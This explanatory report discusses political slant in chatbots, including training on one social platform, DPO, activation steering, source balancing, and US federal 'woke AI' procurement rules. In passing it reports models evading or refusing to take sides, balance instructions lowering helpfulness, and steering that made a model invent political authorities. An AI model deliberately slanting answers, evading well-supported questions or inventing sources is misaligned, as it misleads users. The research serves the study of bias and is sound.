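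This is strong evidence for the defenders, because the same base model ended up with different politics depending on which examples it was trained on. The examples also cause the side effects. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse or avoid taking sides, and a model that copies this may also be evasive when a question has a well-supported answer. A model that writes training examples for another can also pass on its slant. Rozado suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's lean might have reached other companies' chatbots this way, although he doubted that this could explain the lean in all of them.

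### Training on preferences between answers

In preference training, the developer supplies two answers to the same question and marks one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model, calculates the error for each pair as:

error = −ln σ(β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer))

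The method measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. With β at 0.1, the error starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.49 when the preferred answer is ten times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected answer is a tenth as likely.

The model can learn only from differences between the two answers in a pair. If both favour a higher minimum wage and one is better organised, the model learns to write organised answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in two standard collections differ far more in style than in stance. They describe the effect of training on these pairs on the models' stances as minimal, though one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

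The researchers then created 9,453 pairs of directly opposed answers. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) strongly reinforced a stance the model already tended to take, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. A method using a separate reward model barely moved it at the usual settings. This is a problem for a one-platform model, because correcting it means training against an existing lean.

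*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DPO could make models resist loaded requests. Five small open models summarised transcripts of 100 videos from the US Congress, and a larger model rated the summaries from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). Neutral requests produced average scores between 3.6 and 4.7, depending on the model. Requests containing phrases such as "systemic oppression" or "traditional American values" lowered the averages to between 1.2 and 2.5. After DPO, summaries produced from the same loaded requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.4. However, the model now overrides part of the user's request, which may be welcome in a summary of a debate but would annoy a trade unionist who wanted a campaign speech.

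Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to avoid this drawback by rewarding balance and helpfulness together. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half the prompts, a judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic, and gave the most credit to answers midway between the two. They multiplied this credit by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but evasive answer earned little. For the other half, they rewarded only helpfulness.

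The researchers then tested models on 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, asking each model to praise and criticise both. One score measured how similar the tone and framing were across a pair, and a second measured how fully the model did what it was asked. They also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website.

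| Model | Similar tone and framing | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without instructions | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The trained Qwen model beat every leading model in the comparison on both scores. The percentages are averages of three-point ratings, so 61.5% does not mean that 61.5% of the pairs were fair, but it leaves room for a good deal of uneven treatment. The model also became more compliant, with refusals on a separate test falling from 4% to zero, so any refusals that a developer wanted to keep would be lost too.

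### Steering a model from the inside

Developers can also leave the training alone and adjust the model while it writes. At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in these numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text in the post-trained Llama model. To steer a model, an operator adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations:

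new activations = old activations + α × direction

The sign and size of α set the direction and strength of the steering. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering shifted models' political output in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Tam pushed both the base and post-trained versions of Llama along narrower directions, one linked to attacks on Joe Biden and another to progressive advocacy. At the strongest setting, the internal partisan score moved by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in both versions, but only the base model's text changed. With the anti-Biden push, the base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke", while the post-trained version still described them neutrally.

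So steering along single features could shift the base model but had little effect on the post-trained version that people use. Tam had earlier found that pushing along the full partisan direction did change the post-trained version, but not reliably. It sometimes moved the text towards the wrong side, and it also led the model to invent political authorities. An operator who used this method to cancel out a platform's lean could make the answers less accurate without making them more balanced.

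Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between Llama's partisan knowledge and its answers without removing the knowledge. This would be partly good news for a model trained on one platform, since a chatbot needs to know what partisans think to explain their views. But because the knowledge remains, later changes could restore the link. Tam studied one small model, so larger ones may work differently.

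### Instructions and sources

System prompts, which Musk's company has used to change Grok's answers, are the correction that takes the least work to apply and is easiest to reverse. But they can make answers less helpful. In the table, Claude's tone became more even by 11.5 points with Anthropic's instructions, but its helpfulness fell by 11.9, leaving the average almost unchanged. Phan and colleagues found that many fully helpful answers had become only partly helpful. In the earlier example, the trade unionist and the café owner would get speeches that were more similar but both weaker.

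More detailed instructions did better in the simpler task of summarising congressional transcripts. Panchagnula and colleagues told their models to identify the policy, list the arguments for and against it, open neutrally however the user framed the request, and commit to covering both sides. Summaries written in response to loaded requests then scored between 3.2 and 4.9 for neutrality, about as well as after DPO. These instructions work because the transcript supplies the arguments. If someone asks a model trained on one platform about wages without giving it a document, the answer depends on the arguments the model learned from that platform's posts.

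An operator can balance the documents the chatbot retrieves. If a search of the invented platform returned ten posts in proportion to what its users write, six or seven would favour A. The operator could require five from each side, or add sources from outside the platform. Unlike reweighting, retrieval can give the model arguments it never saw in training. But equal numbers can make a fringe claim look like half of a serious debate.

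Better sources do not guarantee a balanced answer either. In the tests on Congress, Llama-3-8B received the same transcripts whether the request was neutral or loaded, but its neutrality score fell from 4.66 after neutral requests to 1.11 after liberal ones and 1.29 after conservative ones. A related model with almost nine times as many parameters did only slightly better. The tests did not involve a search engine, but they suggest that a chatbot can turn balanced search results into a one-sided answer if the user's request is slanted.

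### Rephrased questions, long conversations and new topics

A correction is of limited use if it works only on the questions used in training. Phan and colleagues' method carried over well to differently worded requests. It raised a Qwen model's score from 82% to 98% on an even-handedness test published by Anthropic, which uses prompts quite unlike the training prompts.

The improvement also carried over to a task very different from political writing. The researchers had the model choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people, and used its choices to estimate how it valued people of different political orientations relative to moderates. Before training, these values typically differed from equality by a factor of about 28. Afterwards, they differed by a factor of about 5, a large improvement but still far from equal treatment.

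Evidence on long conversations is weaker, because Phan and colleagues tested only single exchanges. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-plays about subjects such as unions and school sports, each with four stages of increasing pressure to take a position. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the models moved by an average of 0.6 points between the first and last stages, and none moved by more than 8.5. But they took much firmer positions than when asked directly, scoring 4.5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1. In the later stages, their answers also varied more when the researchers reworded the scenario.

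A chatbot that lists both sides when asked a direct question may therefore still take a side in a role-play, partly because the test tells the model to choose. Tam also suggests that a chatbot may gradually infer a user's party from the conversation and start to write for that party. Llama's partisan knowledge would make this possible, but Tam's experiments did not include long conversations.

Corrections may also weaken outside the language and country that developers had in mind. In a 2024 study described in Communications of the ACM, five open models answered a German voting-advice quiz, and their answers were more partisan in German than in English. Phan and colleagues trained and tested on topics mainly from American and Western politics, and they expect that other countries would need different ones.

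A larger gap in the case for one-platform models is that Llama, Qwen and GPT-3.5 all learned from broad collections of text before anyone tried to change their politics. Post-training could teach a one-platform model the form of a balanced answer, with one paragraph for supporters and one for opponents. But if the platform's posts left out what opponents would want in their paragraph, a thousand prompts are unlikely to teach the model all of it.

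### Who sets the middle

Every method of correction needs a target, and somebody has to choose it. Rozado's DepolarizingGPT learned moderation from one think tank and a book by Steve McIntosh. Many people on the left and right would reject McIntosh's idea of a sensible synthesis. Phan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both to write the left-leaning and right-leaning samples and to judge how close each answer came to the midpoint. If its right-leaning samples were milder than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint would be too far left, and the trained model would learn to treat that position as balanced. The researchers checked the samples for this problem and used a different model, GPT-5.5, for the final scores, but they did not try samples written by people.

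Khetan and Khetan asked three AI models to judge the political slant of a response designed to be balanced. On a scale where zero is the centre, the models scored it an average of 15.5 points to the left. A developer who used those judges to train a chatbot to score zero would push it to the right of that response. Whether this would correct a slant or create one depends on whether the judges' scores or the researchers' design better reflects balance.

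Phan and colleagues point out that even an accurate midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the position most people could accept. They suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and recommend policy. A target set by such a group could have more legitimacy than one set by a judge model.

Later training can add a slant about as easily as it can remove one, which weakens the defenders' case. The same techniques produced DepolarizingGPT, RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT with similar effort, and users cannot tell from a confident answer which kind of training a chatbot received. If a platform's owner built the model, that company would also choose the raters and decide when the chatbot was balanced enough.

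## The case that the open web is already slanted

Some people who distrust the leading chatbots accept that a platform's posts lean politically, but think the usual training data is no better. Most models learn from web pages, news, books and reference works. If that mix already leans left, text from a platform with different voices could help correct it, and critics of the platform are comparing it with a neutral source that does not exist.

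This argument works only if the usual training mix leans left and the platform's text corrects the lean. Fair evidence supports the first claim. Whether a platform would correct the lean depends on which platform, which years of posts and how much of them the developer uses.

### "Uncorrected data"

In June 2025 Elon Musk was unhappy with how Grok answered divisive questions. He announced that his company would use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model.) According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, he also asked people to suggest "divisive facts" that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless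 factually true". Some people suggested Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories.

Musk was therefore proposing something more drastic than adding posts from X. The model used to correct the data would have learned from uncorrected data, so in practice the people instructing it would have to define what counted as an error. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk fired from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that changing the training data would be expensive but that she would not put it past the company to try.

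Meta blamed the web more directly. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* quotes Meta's explanation, "the types of training data available on the internet". That explanation carries some weight because a large developer knows its own data well. But Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* noted that Meta had not disclosed Llama 4's training data, so outsiders could not check the explanation. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reported that experts saw Meta's move as an effort to please the right, and that Llama already gave more right-wing authoritarian answers than its rivals.

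Dan Schneider, vice president of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, told Fox News that chatbots "disproportionately rely on left-wing media". As an example, Fox's article described three chatbots' answers to a request for the latest developments about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Fox had just reported on crude posts from his old Reddit account. Gemini listed four favourable items before a vague mention of his online past. ChatGPT brought up the posts mainly as material for Republican attacks, and Claude left out the new story. Schneider noted that Grok credited Fox's reporting, and he praised Grok for showing users its sources. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology or candidate.

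This was one question about one candidate, and Fox was judging chatbots that had left out its own story. The example also concerns retrieval, because the story was only days old and none of the models could have learned it in pretraining. Training on a different platform's posts would not have helped, but searching a wider range of outlets might have.

Analyst Matthew Burtell of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, described "general ideological bias, not just in a particular model, but across the spectrum", with models tending to lean centre left. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* reports that the institute wants companies to disclose how they design their systems, which values they prioritise and how they test for bias. An industry-wide lean would be expected if rival companies trained their models on much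 the same web, but their similar post-training methods could also produce it.

### Whether developers or data are to blame

Vice President JD Vance blames the developers. In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, he said the creators of virtually every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". He said that without public accountability, they will build their worldview into every answer. webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) also gives his one example, a claim that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender.

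Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had made an exception for Musk, "the one guy who's been caught doing it". Musk has openly pushed for changes to Grok's answers. Her reply shows that Vance's worry applies to Musk too, but not that other companies' chatbots are balanced.

Meta's and Vance's explanations call for different remedies. If Meta is right that the web causes the lean, even a conservative developer would get it by default, and different training text could reduce it. If Vance is right that developers add the lean on purpose, new text offers little protection, because the same people would still control post-training. The research described earlier gives some support to both data and post-training as causes, because base models showed a mild lean and finished chatbots showed a stronger one.

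The evidence gives much less support to the claim that the slant is intentional. Rozado, whose tests did much to establish that chatbots lean left, warned against treating the results as proof that companies deliberately inject their politics. In a passage quoted by The Daily Signal, he suggested that the lean could be "an unintentional byproduct of annotators' instructions or dominant cultural norms and behaviors".

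### What the web contains and what crawlers can reach

The best direct evidence on the web's politics is Ceron and colleagues' count for OLMo 3, in which left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1. The true ratio may be higher, because their sorting method recognised right-leaning articles more reliably than left-leaning ones (75% against 59%). If the same rates held for the collection, and the method mislabelled no neutral documents, the corrected ratio would be:

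1.8 × 0.75 / 0.59 ≈ 2.3

That supports Meta's claim, though OLMo 3 is one developer's selection from the web, and other companies filter differently.

A study by the Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm founded by Democratic strategists, suggests the opposite. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* says PSG Consulting commissioned the report. PSG released it in February 2026 with Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder, PSG's president, wants governments to regulate AI. The sponsors therefore had a stake in an alarming result, much as conservative groups have a stake in finding a left lean.

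*AI's Hidden Bias* (BriefGlance, 2026) gives the results of a study of how accessible 153 American news and political websites were to 27 AI crawlers, the programs that collect web text for training. The researchers took each site's political lean and factual reliability from the ratings service Media Bias/Fact Check. Centre-left sites were less than 40% accessible, and far-right sites nearly 80%. Sites rated "very low" for accuracy were about 90% accessible, compared with less than 50% for those rated "high". Many respected outlets block crawlers to protect their work or to sell access to it. *AI's Hidden Bias* argues that licensing deals don't restore the balance, because conservative text can reach developers through both crawling and licences.

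The study measured permission to collect text, not how much of it ends up in a model. Suppose centre-left outlets publish three times as much as far-right ones. If crawlers can reach 40% of the centre-left text and 80% of the far-right text, the centre-left still supplies 60% of what they collect. A developer may also hold copies of pages from before a site began blocking crawlers, and the sample leaves out encyclopaedias, academic papers and most of the rest of the web. PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) describes the largest single source of training data as "structurally skewed", which is a stronger claim than a survey of 153 sites can support.

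The two findings are compatible, because left-leaning text could outnumber right-leaning text in existing collections while becoming harder to collect. If centre-left publishers keep blocking crawlers and developers don't license enough of their work, newer collections could move to the right, and the case for a right-leaning counterweight would weaken.

Web text can also lean in ways other than left or right. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* describes research finding that popular models had picked up the biases of governments that control the flow of information, particularly when answering in those countries' languages. Adding more writing by American conservatives to the training text would do little to correct this.

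### How much a platform would correct

Suppose the web's partisan text is 64% left-leaning, which is what a ratio of 1.8 to 1 implies, and a developer adds posts from X. If X supplies a share s of the political text and a share p of its posts lean left, then:

left-leaning share of the mix = (1 − s) × 0.64 + s × p

Törnberg's figures put p at about 0.42 for posts from 2024, and at about 0.67 for posts from 2020 and 2024 combined.

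| X's share of the political text | Left-leaning share, using 2024 posts | Left-leaning share, using 2020 and 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% |
| 29% | 58% | 65% |
| 64% | 50% | 66% |
| All | 42% | 67% |

The 29% comes from the earlier invented example, in which X supplied 4% of the training text. The table is only an illustration because it combines two different measures. Ceron and colleagues sorted documents by their content, while Törnberg estimated how the people who wrote the posts voted.

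People who want X as a counterweight to the web have a point if the data includes only posts from 2024. Adding a moderate amount of X then brings the mix closer to even, and X alone, at 42%, would be closer to an even split than the web alone. When older posts are included, X does not correct the web's slant. This is a serious problem for a one-platform model because it would need many years of the archive.

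A small, unusually partisan group writes most of the posts on the platform, so an even count of left and right posts would not make it representative either. Suppose a developer balances left-leaning newspaper editorials with right-leaning replies on X. Even if the totals matched, a café owner who opposes a higher minimum wage would find her side represented by one-line retorts and the other side by full editorials. The model would also learn that the two kinds of text look different, so when a user asks a calm question about wages, it might still draw mainly on the editorials. The added posts would mostly affect how it writes posts.

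If conservative arguments are missing from the web text, conservative books and magazines would be a better supplement than short posts. Adding any extra source to a mix is much less risky than relying on it alone. Meta added social media posts to the mix for Llama 4. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page describing one of the models, lists public Facebook and Instagram posts alongside publicly available and licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* puts that model's total at about 40 trillion tokens, but its passage on data sources doesn't give the posts' share. If the posts were slanted, the other sources could offset some of the slant, but very little could offset it in a model trained on one platform.

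Supporters of the remedy can reply that some counterweight is better than none. They only need to show that a mix with X is less lopsided than one without it, not that X is representative. This is a good reply when the developer adds a platform to a broad collection and checks the effect issue by issue, since the overall balance could improve while the balance on abortion or trade gets worse. It does not justify removing the broad collection, which the platform was meant to balance.

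### Slant and factual accuracy

Some complaints about slant are disputes over facts. How many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is a factual question, although economists disagree about the answer. Whether higher pay for some workers justifies the loss of other people's jobs is a question of values. A chatbot can stay neutral on values by explaining both positions, but it should report the factual evidence and how uncertain it is, even if the evidence favors one side.

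An accurate chatbot can look partisan. If one party's supporters often reject a well-established finding, a chatbot that reports it will agree with the other party more often. A chatbot can look left-wing in the United States for saying that human activity is warming the planet, and right-wing for saying that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of energy. A test that only counts agreement with each party would record both answers as slant.

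But accuracy probably does not explain the whole lean. Fulay and colleagues' reward models, trained only to prefer true statements, strongly favoured left-leaning ones on both climate, where some disputes are factual, and labour unions, where many are about values. A chatbot can also slant an answer by leaving things out, even if every sentence is true, as Fox News accused the chatbots of doing with Platner.

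Musk's idea of divisive facts has a sound basis, since some true claims are unpopular and a model should still report them. But unpopularity isn't evidence of truth, and a developer who selected text because respectable outlets rejected it would collect a great deal of Holocaust denial along with some neglected facts. The Dewey Square findings raise a similar problem. If the least accurate sites are the easiest to crawl, adding whatever right-leaning text is available to balance the news might make the model less accurate. Conservatives could answer that the accuracy ratings reflect the raters' politics.

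The report on the Dewey Square research also criticises what it calls "AI Bothsides-ism", in which developers who want to seem neutral give competing claims equal standing whatever the evidence. Critics fear a chatbot that treats vaccine science and anti-vaccine conspiracy theories as equals. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that published Rozado's 2025 study, wants AI to be accurate about facts and neutral on "lawful normative views", meaning opinions about what people or governments should do. Many of those critics could accept this distinction, but it is hard to apply when people disagree about whether a question is factual.

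### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 that tried to make both accuracy and neutrality requirements in federal contracts. He said at the signing that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order applies only to government purchases. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles.

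The order's first principle is "truth-seeking". Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

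This definition does not specify where the political middle is. It also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in DEI, although researchers study both with data. A model that summarised this research honestly might satisfy the truth-seeking principle, yet an official might accuse it of breaking the neutrality principle. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice.

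A one-platform model might well pass. The ban covers judgments that developers encode intentionally, and a model can absorb a platform's lean unintentionally. Even deliberate judgments are acceptable if the vendor discloses them, for instance by publishing the system prompt. The order also defines a large language model as one trained on "vast, diverse datasets", so the rules may not cover a model trained on one platform.

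The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. They must ask vendors for a usage policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics. The memo does not require vendors to state how much training text came from each source, so an agency could buy a one-platform model without learning exactly how much of its training text came from that platform. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

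The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then came close to making a rule about training text. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the GSA's June 2026 draft required contractors to "ensure" neutrality and named training-data selection as one way to introduce ideology. A developer who chose a platform for its politics could have broken that rule before post-training began. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft.

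The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, is much weaker. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and called the original requirement unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

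The executive order remains in force, and agencies are still applying it. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 gave purchasing staff sample contract language and told them compliance is mandatory. The GSA's wording could change again because formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

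## The case that no model can be neutral, so users need balance or choice

Attempts to correct a model's political slant, through later training or different training text, assume that a neutral point exists. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that it does. They argue that every answer to a political question takes a position, so developers should offer users a fair range of views or a choice between models whose political leanings are clear.

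On this argument, a political lean does not by itself disqualify a model trained on one platform. The model could still serve people if it can present views that the platform's users reject, or if other models serve the people it cannot.

### Why every answer takes some position

A chatbot that answers a question about the minimum wage has to choose which fact to put first. Opening with the number of workers who would get a raise draws readers' attention to those workers, while opening with an estimate of lost jobs draws it to the unemployed. The chatbot also has to choose a name for the policy, and "a living wage" and "a wage mandate" suggest different conclusions. Recommending a small rise phased in over several years isn't neutral either, because some people support that policy and others oppose it.

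In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it, for several reasons. Moderate views are political positions too. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people rank below other values. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even if an answer were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because its effects are uncertain and outsiders cannot be sure what the developer intended. A model's output is also partly random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a lopsided reply.

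These are good arguments against perfect neutrality, but they don't show that all models are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues themselves quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A chatbot that writes equally good speeches for the trade unionist and the café owner is closer to neutral than one that doesn't, even if nobody can locate the exact middle. So the owner of a model trained on one platform cannot excuse a large lean by pointing out that every model leans.

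A narrower kind of neutrality may also be possible. Fisher and colleagues mention neutrality of justification, which requires only that a rule be justified without assuming that one idea of the good life is better than others. A developer might meet this requirement with a rule such as "help with any lawful campaign speech", even if the rule helps one party more in practice.

### Eight ways to get closer

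Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four of them (refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency) apply to a single answer. Three apply to one system's behaviour as a whole, and one, neutrality through diversity, applies to all the AI systems people use.

| Technique | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | It frustrates users, and is unfair if the model refuses one side more often |
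| Avoidance | Related information, but no direct answer | It can confuse users, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Somebody must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label admitting it | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The same treatment for every user and for comparable topics | It rules out personal advice |
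| Reflective neutrality | Answers that mirror the user's own politics | It can reinforce what the user already believes |
| System transparency | A public account of the model's overall lean | The lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different politics | Models contradict each other, and unsafe ones may spread |

A developer cannot use all eight at once. For example, under reflective neutrality the trade unionist and the café owner get different answers to the same question, which uniform neutrality does not allow.

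In early 2025 Fisher and colleagues checked which techniques existing chatbots used. On 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own. A human check of a small sample found 75% agreement with its classifications, so small differences between models mean little.

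A model trained on one platform could use most of these techniques as well as any other model. It can refuse a question or attach a label without having learned anything about conservatism or socialism. But reasonable pluralism requires it to identify the reasonable views and describe how their supporters defend them.

### One question, three aims

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values conflict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Overton pluralism means showing the range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the set of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests. Distributional pluralism means giving answers that vary in the same proportions as opinion in some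 population.

Suppose someone asks, "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" An Overton answer might explain that some people want a large rise because full-time work should cover the cost of living, and others want small yearly rises tied to prices. Some would let each region set its own rate. Others would freeze or abolish the minimum because they fear that unskilled workers will never get a first job. Sorensen and colleagues write the window for a question x as the set:

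W(x) = {every answer y that is a reasonable answer to x}

An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. One suggested way to find the window of reasonable answers is to survey people and group their replies.

A corpus drawn from one platform would lack any argument that nobody there made, such as the one about poor regions in the earlier example. A developer who compiled the window from the same posts would not notice the omission, so the survey would have to include people outside the platform.

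One-platform models might be more useful as parts of a larger system. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier design, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model draws on several smaller models, each specialised in one community, and another model merges their contributions. Models trained on X, Reddit and Truth Social could serve as the smaller models. The paper's own method trains a single small model to present the range of views directly, which is simpler but requires that model to be able to express them all.

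There is little evidence yet on whether people from different groups would recognise their own views in such answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed research available up to October 2026. Only four of the studies it included dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four treated the population as a single group.

To get a steerable answer, the café owner might add, "Answer as someone who puts small businesses first." The chatbot then answers from that perspective, including when she asks a follow-up question. Sorensen and colleagues consider the answer successful if it is faithful to the chosen perspective. They warn that asking for the perspective of a whole group of people can produce a stereotype.

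A one-platform corpus would lack first-hand writing by groups that are rare on the platform. Only 1% of Republicans use Bluesky, so a model trained there would learn about Republicans mainly from other people's descriptions of them. If asked to argue as a Republican, it might produce the caricature that Bluesky's users like to argue against. The reply would be fluent and would differ from the default answer, so it would pass a careless test. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that a model can respond to a group's name by relying on stereotypes instead of what its members think.

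A distributional answer makes sense only over many conversations. If 60% of a population favour a rise, then 60% of the model's replies should favour one. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give that answer. This is useful to a researcher testing a survey on a model before paying for real respondents. It is much less useful to someone who asks once, because 40% of users would get only the case against a rise.

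For a model trained on one platform, the choice of the group g matters most. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could improve the match by pretraining on more text from the population they want to represent. By that reasoning, a model trained on X would suit anyone who wants to represent the people who post on X. But its corpus would leave out most of the wider public, because 18% of American adults use X and a small minority of those users write most of the posts.

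Post-training might then worsen even the model's match with the platform. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on survey questions about world affairs, and every post-trained version was further from people's answers than its base model. For Google's Gemma, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent tests by Jang and colleagues suggested the same effect.

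A model can also match the views of a whole population while being badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that can be applied to the minimum wage. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour a rise. A model that swaps the two figures correctly puts overall support at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. A developer who checked only the total could release a chatbot that mixes up the views of employers and unions.

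### The argument for openly partisan models

If no chatbot can be neutral, perhaps there should be several with different politics, just as there are left-wing and right-wing newspapers. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity and trace it to the "marketplace of ideas", the belief that good ideas win through open competition. They think today's market falls short because most models lean liberal.

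This is the most favourable argument for one-platform models, because it does not require each model to serve everyone. A model trained on X would not have to satisfy Bluesky's users if those users had an equally good model of their own. But the argument holds only if such alternatives exist and users know which way each model leans.

Andrew Torba, who runs the right-wing social platform Gab, made a similar case when he launched a set of chatbots in early 2024. "Every AI chatbot carries the bias of its creators," he wrote, according to a WIRED report quoted on downes.ca, and he thought this bias was usually left-wing. According to Schaul's (2026) Washington Post article, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in 2023 to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but said the real solution was to let users personalise it, because "neutral"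 means different things to different people. Altman's approach has users choose settings within one chatbot rather than choose between chatbots, as Torba's does.

Gab's main chatbot is Arya, which the company says it "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Blue Square Alliance, an advocacy group that criticises Gab, quotes an email in which Torba called Arya the only model to test consistently as right-wing. WIRED could not establish which language model Gab's chatbots used, and there is no evidence that Arya was trained mainly on posts from Gab's own platform.

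Trump's media company launched a test version of Truth Search AI, the assistant on Truth Social, in August 2025. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Very Own Truth Social AI Evaluates His Interview Transcripts* (2026) shows that it was still running in October 2026. The company pays for access to Perplexity, an AI search service that lets its customers choose which sources an answer may draw on. The company did not train a model on Truth Social's posts.

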